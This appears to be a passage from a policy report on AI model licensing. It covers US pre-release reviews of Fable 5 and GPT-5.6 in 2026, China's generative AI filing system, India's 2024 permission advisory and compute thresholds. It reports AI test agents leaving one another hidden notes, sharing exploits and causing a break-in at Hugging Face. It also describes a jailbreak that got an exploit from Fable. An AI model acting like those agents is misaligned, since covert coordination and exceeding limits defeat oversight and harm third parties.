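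Faced with that, many small firms would stop adapting models and rent access to one from a licensed company, leading to the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Others would choose a smaller open model below the threshold. Some would carry on without reporting it, because adapting a model takes few chips and an inspector has little to notice until the firm sells something. This last group is closest to the people de Soto described, with lawful aims, compliance costs out of proportion to their business, and a low chance of detection. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem by registering only large developers, though a small firm that adapted a frontier model might still have to publish a report on it.

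Falling costs could enlarge this group if the law defines a frontier model by a fixed number of operations, because cheaper chips would let more companies reach that number. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $50 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost about $6 million in six years. Better algorithms would let some equally capable models escape the law, because they achieve the same ability with fewer operations. If language models matched the 44-fold improvement in image classifiers, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴, which would be below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

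A licence based on what a model can do would keep covering models with the same capabilities as they became cheaper. The Sanders and Casar bill tends towards this approach, with its adjustable definition and its ban on models that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. A licence of this kind would apply to a growing number of small companies, so the typical applicant would come to resemble the small firm in the table, for which the direct cost matters as well as the delay. Each applicant would also wait longer unless the regulator hired staff as fast as applications grew.

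## The United States' review of models before release in 2026

The Trump administration began reviewing frontier models before any of those bills became law. In June 2026 it used a legal order to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and a request to delay the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13 days. President Trump had signed an executive order that month disclaiming any licensing requirement. Officials and their critics disagree about whether companies now need permission to release a model.

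### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and shared it only with selected partners, The Information reported. Anthropic apparently chose to do this itself, because Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a June request as the first time the government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On May 5 the Department of Commerce announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

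Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The section of the order describing the framework does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

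That clause only stops officials from interpreting the section as giving them a licensing power. They keep their powers under other laws, and the Department of Commerce used one of those ten days later.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

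Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's tests found that every weaker model it tried could write the same code, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding work more often than before. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the controls and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was back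 on sale on July 1.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group, and that about 20 companies got access that day. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the general release, which followed on July 9.

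### The framework that nobody could photograph

A White House official said on August 3 that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline but declined to say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials took invited companies through the final text. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so participants have had to work largely from memory. The White House still had not published the framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined the system on October 13.

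What outsiders know comes from the executive order and from people who attended the briefings.

| | Executive order | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | No single contact named | Officials from several agencies review models; companies were still unsure in September whom to approach |
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold, as decided by the NSA director | Closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, with neither term defined |
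| What to provide | Access to the model | A version as close to release as possible, kept in a high-security environment |
| How long | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with no known rule for extensions |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | Unknown |

The 30 days in the order run up to the model's release to the trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as running up to public release. The order does not limit how long the partners then have exclusive access, so the public could wait well over 30 days. Tech Policy Press argues that the GPT-5.6 case left open when the clock starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. It proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model. The government would then bear the consequences of a slow review, much as it did in Lima when the city let low-risk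 shops open before the inspector came.

The same vagueness makes appeals harder. The clause denying enforceable rights is standard in executive orders and does not stop a company from suing under another law, but the company needs a decision to challenge. The White House says it neither grants nor refuses permission, so a company that officials ask to wait may never receive a refusal that a judge could review. The export controls did produce a written decision, but the department withdrew it after 18 days, which is little time for a court case.

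### Unpublished rules in Lima and Washington

On June 12, Anthropic was in a position similar to that of Lima's shopkeepers, who once faced safety inspections with unpublished requirements. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Two weeks later, after the partial approval of Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the officials.

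Secrecy has a better justification here than it had in Lima. A developer that knew the classified test could train its model to pass, and a published list of worrying abilities might give attackers ideas. By contrast, a shopkeeper who knows the wiring rules installs safer wiring. But these reasons apply only to the test and its threshold, which the order classifies. The order does not classify the framework, and telling companies which office to contact would not help attackers. The White House official explained that the administration need not broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified."

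The secrecy is also less evenly spread than in Lima, where the rules were obscure to every shopkeeper. Three of the largest AI companies helped revise the American rules, and smaller developers worry that this will entrench those companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Some of the rules may not exist yet. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards), so governments have no standard for when to act. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily someone could find the technique. If officials adopted the scale, developers would have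 something like the inspection checklist that Lima published in 2006.

### Whether the review is voluntary

The administration says it does not license model releases. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios about GPT-5.6, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". On this account, OpenAI agreed to a request, CAISI's testing was voluntary, and the export controls addressed a specific risk in one company's models and ended once the department was satisfied. The controls were a licence requirement, but they applied only to that company's products and were not a licensing system for the industry.

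Critics on the right and left say that a licensing system exists in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Saif Khan, who advised Biden's administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted from Politico. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that Trump could use an unwritten power to punish enemies or favour a company in which his family has invested.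 It calls on Congress to require disclosure and court review.

The Center for American Progress goes beyond the evidence when it says the administration is punishing companies for refusing requests. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, and had not refused a review. The order came after a new report of a jailbreak. The episode shows that a company can lose its product even if it cooperates, but it is still unknown what happens to a company that declines.

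OpenAI had good reason to accept the request rather than risk a shutdown. When it launched its preview on June 26, Fable had been off the market for two weeks with no announced end. The preview lasted 13 days. If OpenAI expected that length and feared that refusing would lead to a 60-day shutdown, it would lose fewer days on average by accepting if the chance of a shutdown was above 13/60, or about 22%. If it expected a shutdown to last only 19 days, the chance would have to exceed about 68%. These figures exclude revenue from the preview customers and the damage an abrupt withdrawal does to a company's reputation, both of which favour accepting.

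Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic fit this reasoning. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making government control of access "the long-term default" but called the limited preview the strongest path to a wider release. On June 30, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which additional partners could use Mythos 5. Neither company was legally required to act as it did, so "de facto licensing" fairly describes how the largest developers were treated that summer. It is less clear whether the term describes a lasting system, since both cases came before the framework was finished.

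Just Security argues that the order cites no law that would allow a general permit and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one. Informal pressure avoids that obstacle because a court has nothing to overturn when a company agrees to a request.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic complied within hours but objected publicly that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It then offered more cooperation, including earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse. These commitments will continue to require money and staff time after the delay that prompted them.

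According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

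All three companies chose to work with officials, and they probably could not have hidden a release to millions of people. Moving abroad would not have helped Anthropic quickly either, because the June 12 letter covered transfers of its models anywhere in the world. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. That forecast concerns competition and does not show that any developer relocated.

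### How long the delays were

Some of the year's delays came from the government and others from the companies themselves.

| Restriction | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 withdrawn, June 12 to July 1 | Government order | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 12 until the partial approval of June 26 | Government order | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 companies, June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
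| Anthropic's next model: start of main training postponed | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's new frontier models: wait before use in capabilities research | Anthropic | 14 days each |

The last two entries come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30. Amodei said that the company had postponed the training to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The training delay is longer than the GPT-5.6 and Fable delays combined, so attributing it to government review would more than double the apparent delay from review. The April restriction on Mythos should be left out for the same reason.

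De Soto's registration test took 289 days, 15 times as long as Fable's absence and 22 times as long as GPT-5.6's preview. The gap is smaller relative to the product's life. GPT-5.6 had 56 days on general sale before Astra arrived on September 3, and would have had 69 without the preview. The preview took up 19% of those 69 days, and a full 30-day review would have taken up 43%. A developer could avoid some of this delay by starting the review while it finished its own tests, but officials have asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, which leaves less time for the two to overlap.

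Fable's delay was also more disruptive than its length suggests, because its customers had had the model for three days when they lost it without warning. GPT-5.6's customers were waiting for something new. A Lima shopkeeper could keep an existing shop running while waiting for a licence, as most did.

### Use inside the company

The framework appears to limit a developer's use of its own finished model while the model awaits approval. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, employees would have restricted access to a model during the 30-day review, and the company would have to keep detailed logs of who used it. If a model speeds up a company's research, losing it for a month could harm the company more than the lost sales. The June 12 letter also affected internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

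These limits would apply only near the end of development. A company could use a model internally for months, submit it when it was almost ready to sell, and lose access for the final 30 days. If it never planned to release the model, it would not have to submit it at all, because the order counts the 30 days back from a planned release. The more a company gains from private use, the stronger its reason to postpone the review, and postponing it would break no rule.

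A check shortly before release can come too late for a model that does damage during testing, as an incident at OpenAI shows. In early May, agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository, and came to share partial exploits and divide up tasks. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced a later break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to this behaviour. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 adds that the final framework had no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

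### Smaller and foreign developers

The evidence from the summer of 2026 comes from companies that were unusually easy to supervise. Anthropic and OpenAI had shown the government their models before launch, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, made the report that led to the June 12 order. Noncompliance was almost certain to be detected, and each company had a large American business to lose. De Soto's theory predicts compliance under these conditions, so their compliance is weak evidence against it. The delays were also far too short to test how these companies would respond to a 289-day wait.

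The summer provides almost no evidence about small developers, because the framework probably excludes most of them. It also excludes open models, so their developers avoid the wait but may still lose customers. Nolan reports a fear that buyers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved", and developers of open models are unsure whether they could submit one. In the decision rule, approval would add to the value of legal status, but only for companies that can get approval. In Lima, some owners could not get a licence at any price because their buildings did not qualify.

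Foreign developers have even less reason to take part. A source told Axios that the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Restricting only American companies would still be worthwhile if their models could do things that no others could, but by Anthropic's account that was not true in the Fable case. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, and the June 12 letter did not apply to it.

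## China's registration of AI services and India's permission rule

The United States could not delay Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, but China regulates Moonshot. Since August 15, 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services. In March 2024, India told firms to get the government's permission before releasing untested models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. Both governments tried to control deployment, and neither required a licence for a training run.

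### A filing that works as a licence

Seven Chinese government bodies jointly issued the rules, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives in English. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for public services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that this generally covers any chatbot or image generator open to the public. In 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

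The rules exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public on the mainland, and they contain no compute threshold. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without filing, while a three-person team that offers the public a homework chatbot has to file. It is unclear whether the rules cover products sold only to businesses, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials may expect a filing for some of them.

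The filing is formally a registration and grew out of a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video. That rule required companies to report an algorithm within ten working days after launching the service. For generative AI, officials added a second, much harder procedure before launch. Scholars disagree about what to call it. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who writes that regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The interviews support Sheehan. Officials can try a model before the public does and keep it offline if they dislike its answers, so the filing is in practice a licence.

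### The steps

A company with its own model goes through roughly six steps:

1. It files its algorithm under the older system, which is largely a formality. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination of this and the newer procedure a "dual filing" requirement.
2. It tests its training data and its model against a national standard and writes a security self-assessment.
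3. It sends the provincial internet regulator that report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts for the officials.
4. The officials, or contractors working for them, question the model. If they object to its answers, the company adjusts the model and they try again.
5. The national regulator reviews the filing, sometimes with other ministries.
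6. The regulator publishes the service's name and filing number, and the company displays the number in its product.

Bit Wise's sources disagree on the fourth step. Some said that provinces test models themselves, and others said that provinces only forward the documents. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that the city recommended Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant for filing and that several national authorities then reviewed it. The announcement describes the assistant as "approved for operation", wording that people use for a licence.

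The self-assessment follows a standard that took effect in November 2025, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The company must compile at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

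Two further sets of 500 questions test when the model refuses. It must decline the questions in one set and answer those in the other, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

The company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". When staff check at least 4,000 items of the data by hand, at least 96% must be acceptable.

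Chinese developers have a published standard to work from, which American developers lacked in the summer of 2026, when officials would not let them photograph the framework. But Chinese officials have not published the questions they ask from their own test accounts, so a company knows how to test itself without knowing exactly how the regulator will test it. CSET also doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies are releasing new models so quickly.

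The tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking or help with building weapons, although "endangering national security" could cover both. A pass rate of 90% may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen. The number of filings is therefore evidence of how well a government can control the release of AI services, but it reveals very little about whether the government has made dangerous models safe.

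### The lighter route

A company whose product sends users' questions to a model that someone else has already filed can register with the provincial regulator instead of completing the full filing. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a business that sells help with Chinese app rules, a company needs the full filing if it runs an open model on its own servers or changes a model's parameters.

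Small developers therefore have a reason to rent a model rather than adapt one, the same shift that the Hawley and Blumenthal bill might cause in the United States. The figures for 2026 are consistent with this shift. In the first ten months of the year, companies registered 520 applications by the lighter route and filed 497 services by the full one. In 2025 they had registered 330 and filed 446. Registration would also have grown faster if there were more apps to build on good models, so the rules may not explain the whole change.

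### Time and cost

Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving applicants one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is about a fifth of the 289 days in de Soto's test. The two-month figure is the officials' own, comes from the city with the most filed models, and may leave out the time a company spends preparing or sending back corrections.

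Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, gives longer estimates: three to six months for the full filing, two to three for the lighter registration, and two to five or more for the older algorithm filing. A company that completed the algorithm filing and then the full filing would need between five and eleven months, a range that includes de Soto's nine and a half. Some companies might wait longer, because a company cannot formally fail. As one lawyer explained to Bit Wise, it adjusts the model and tries again, and a few companies may repeat this for a long time.

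The Interim Measures mention no fee, so the burden of entry is mostly work and waiting. If writing and checking a test question takes five minutes and checking an item of training data takes one, the 3,000 questions would take 250 hours and the 4,000 items 67 hours, or about eight weeks in total for one person. That is little work for a large laboratory, but it would occupy everyone at a three-person firm for more than two and a half weeks, not counting the keyword list, the report or any retraining. The company also has to update its keywords every week and its questions every month, and employ people to monitor the service.

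### How many services have filed

The totals come from the Cyberspace Administration's announcements. Cui (2025) gives the earliest, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers the first two months of 2026. The latest are in the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20. Each monthly rate is the average since the date in the row above.

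| By the end of | Services filed | Applications registered | New filings a month | New registrations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 20 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37 | 28 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 24 | 23 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 53 | 42 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 67 | 112 |

The older algorithm register is much longer. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,000 companies across the two systems in April 2025. Many were simple, such as a program that makes product pictures for online shops. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had three each. The totals in the table are therefore a poor measure of how many firms have dealt with the regulator, but a better one of how many have been through the harder review.

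### What happened to those who did not file

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, and the first target it named was failure to file or register. In the first phase, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products by early July, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also took down nine open datasets and more than 1,300 AI products on sale online. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported in September that the second phase focused on harmful content and dealt with about 2,400 more sites and apps. Some of the sites hosted AI characters that produced pornographic text. Operators who refused to fix such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

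The 14,000 is not a count of unregistered services, because the same phase also covered weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and attempts to corrupt training data. If one product in ten was included for failing to file, the campaign found 1,400 of them, not far below the 1,843 services and applications on the two lists at the end of August. That would mean a large informal sector. If it was one in a hundred, the campaign found only 140, and the informal sector would be small.

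The best estimate of the unregistered share is older. Bit Wise cites the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, which counted 305 models in May 2024, nine months after the rules took effect, and found that about 45% were registered. That leaves roughly 168 unregistered, but academic institutes had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. If none of those 60 were registered, about 56% of the rest were. Some of the unregistered models were presumably still awaiting a decision.

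The penalties for a first offence are fairly mild. Unless another law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or give it a deadline to correct the fault. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which a company with millions of users would fear far more than a warning.

The campaign may have led more firms to register. New registrations by the lighter route rose from 28 a month in 2025 to 112 a month in September and October 2026. Inspectors' visits led firms to register in Minas Gerais, but China did not assign its inspections at random, and growth in the number of AI businesses could also explain the rise. Chinese entrepreneurs founded 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026).

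### Compliance, informality or exit

Compliance was widespread among companies that serve the public on a large scale. All of China's major technology companies appear in Trivium's data, and foreign firms with a large Chinese business have filed as well. *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the regulator announced filings for the AI built into phones from seven makers, including Apple and Samsung. Apple had offered its AI features in the United States since October 2024. In China it is integrating Alibaba's Qwen model, and an industry source cautioned after the filing that the features might not be available to users immediately.

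There is much less evidence about smaller operators. The gap between those 55,000 new companies and the roughly 1,000 new filings and registrations in the first ten months of 2026 does not mean that nearly all of the companies are informal. Many will sell to other businesses, use AI internally or close before they launch anything. Nobody has published a count of public services that should have filed and did not.

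There is little sign of firms leaving. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some might launch abroad first while they waited for a decision, or sell to businesses instead of consumers, but did not say how many had. Foreign companies held only 0.5% of the registrations that Trivium counted, or about 19. That low share is weak evidence of exit because OpenAI, for example, had never offered ChatGPT to users in mainland China and so had no service to withdraw.

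Control of distribution probably explains much of the compliance. A consumer app has to attract users, so officials can find it where users do. A Bitcoin mine, which China has also tried to ban, needs no customers. During the first phase of the campaign, Huawei added a check for AI filings to its app store. By September, Xiaomi's, OPPO's and vivo's stores also had strict entry rules and were retesting samples of the apps they already carried. A live product has to show which model it uses and that model's filing number, which makes checking easier. The regulator also opened a channel for the public to report violations.

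Hosting works in a similar way. A 2005 Chinese rule bars companies that connect websites to the internet from serving any site that has not made its own, separate filing, so officials usually know who runs a site on the mainland. Under the Interim Measures, the regulator can have services based abroad blocked.

These intermediaries raise two terms of the decision rule, the probability of detection and the value of legal status. Detection is more likely because a few stores inspect thousands of apps on the regulator's behalf. Legal status is worth more because China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 (Cao 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*), and an app that the main stores reject can reach few of them. A shop in Lima's old centre could stay in business without a municipal licence. That difference could explain why a procedure perhaps as slow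 as the one de Soto tested did not keep large numbers of Chinese firms out of the register.

### India's two-week permission rule

India's attempt to require permission for AI models began in February 2024, when Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, accused Google of breaking Indian law over its Gemini chatbot's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On March 1 his ministry sent internet platforms an advisory that required anyone making an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model available to Indian users to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and label the model's output as possibly wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

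The advisory did not define an unreliable model, and read literally, the term covers every language model, since they all make mistakes. It also did not explain how to apply, what evidence the ministry wanted or how long a decision would take. Its legal force was doubtful too. Chandrasekhar presented it as advice and a signal of future regulation, though the text included a warning to platforms about penalties under existing law.

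Founders objected within days. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, whose company builds AI tools for Indian farmers, wrote that he had been a fool to think he could bring the technology to them from San Francisco. Their complaint that needing permission would burden a small firm far more than Google was close to de Soto's. On March 4 Chandrasekhar replied on X that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups were exempt. The advisory had not said this. He also described permission as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue.

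On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the duty to label unreliable models.

India has since avoided licensing. The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for the time being and relied on existing laws and voluntary commitments. In February 2026 the government tightened its rules on AI-generated images, audio and video. Platforms must now label such material and, in many cases, remove unlawful content within three hours of an order. These duties apply to content already online, so a developer can still release a model without permission.

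The advisory lasted two weeks, which is too short to show how Indian developers would have behaved under a permission rule. A firm that ignored it would not have missed the reporting deadline, because the ministry withdrew the advisory on the day the first reports were due. The episode is therefore not evidence that licensing drives AI work underground or abroad, though opponents of licensing can fairly cite it as an example of a badly drafted rule. It does show how people react to an entry cost they cannot estimate. Unlike owners in Belo Horizonte, who misjudged an actual fee, Indian founders had no fee, form or deadline on which to base an estimate. Some of them publicly assumed the worst, and the government gave way.

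### Why one rule lasted

China's full procedure has about six steps, with two levels of government and repeated testing, while India's advisory had only one, so the number of steps does not explain the different outcomes. Chinese developers could read what most of the steps involved, and many had used the older register since 2022. An Indian founder could not tell how long the single step would take. China also had the lighter route for small products from 2024, whereas India's exemption for start-ups rested on a minister's social media post.

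Detection would have been easy in both countries, at least for popular services. India had shown in 2020 that it could act through app stores, when Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores after the government banned it and dozens of other Chinese apps. But in 2024 India had no list of permitted models and no number for them to display, so neither a store nor a customer could have distinguished a permitted chatbot from one whose developer had never applied.

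For that reason permission was also worth much less in India. A Chinese filing gives a developer access to the main app stores, which developers in India already had. The benefit in India was the insurance against lawsuits that Chandrasekhar had described, which no court had tested.

Politics also mattered, because India's government was weeks from a general election and courting technology investors, and the founders who objected could do so openly. Chinese companies have less room to protest, but they have some influence. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures was stricter than the final version, and Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard against which they now test their models. A democracy that copied the Chinese procedure would have to defend it against critics in public and in court, and might not have a regulator that already supervised the app stores.

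## Compute thresholds and staying below them

China's filing rule covers a homework chatbot built by three people but exempts a very large training run if the model is never released to the public. The European Union and three US states take nearly the opposite approach. Their frontier AI laws apply based on the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and they exempt most small developers. A developer above the threshold has to test, document and report, but does not need permission to train or release a model, so it has little reason to operate illegally. It might still choose to train a slightly smaller model to avoid most of these duties.

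### Where the lines are

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate a model's total. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them at 40% of that speed. It reaches 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in 289 days (the match with de Soto's figure is a coincidence). The other method starts from the model, and its usual rule of thumb is

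training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's line and well below the American one.

| Rule | Threshold | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
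| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, since amendments of March 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Enacted |

President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required developers to report to the government if they trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had reached that threshold when the order was issued. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado sees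 no strong technical basis for the number, but the states copied it anyway.

New York's law at first went further than California's by covering distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. Apart from these, it applied only to models whose training computation cost at least $100 million. The March amendments removed both provisions.

Crossing the EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. The American laws give regulators no equivalent power.

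### What a covered developer has to do

The table lists the main duties of a developer above the EU's threshold and of a large developer under California's SB 53 as enacted.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | None for passing the threshold |
| Documents | Technical file, information for businesses that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Published safety framework, reviewed every year; public report on each new frontier model by the time of release |
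| Risk | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; reduce systemic risks; protect it from theft | Assess catastrophic risks as the framework sets out; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

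In the EU, developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must also provide the documents in the second row, with some exemptions for open models. In California, a developer above 10²⁶ but below the revenue threshold must still publish a report on each frontier model and report incidents, but doesn't need a full safety framework.

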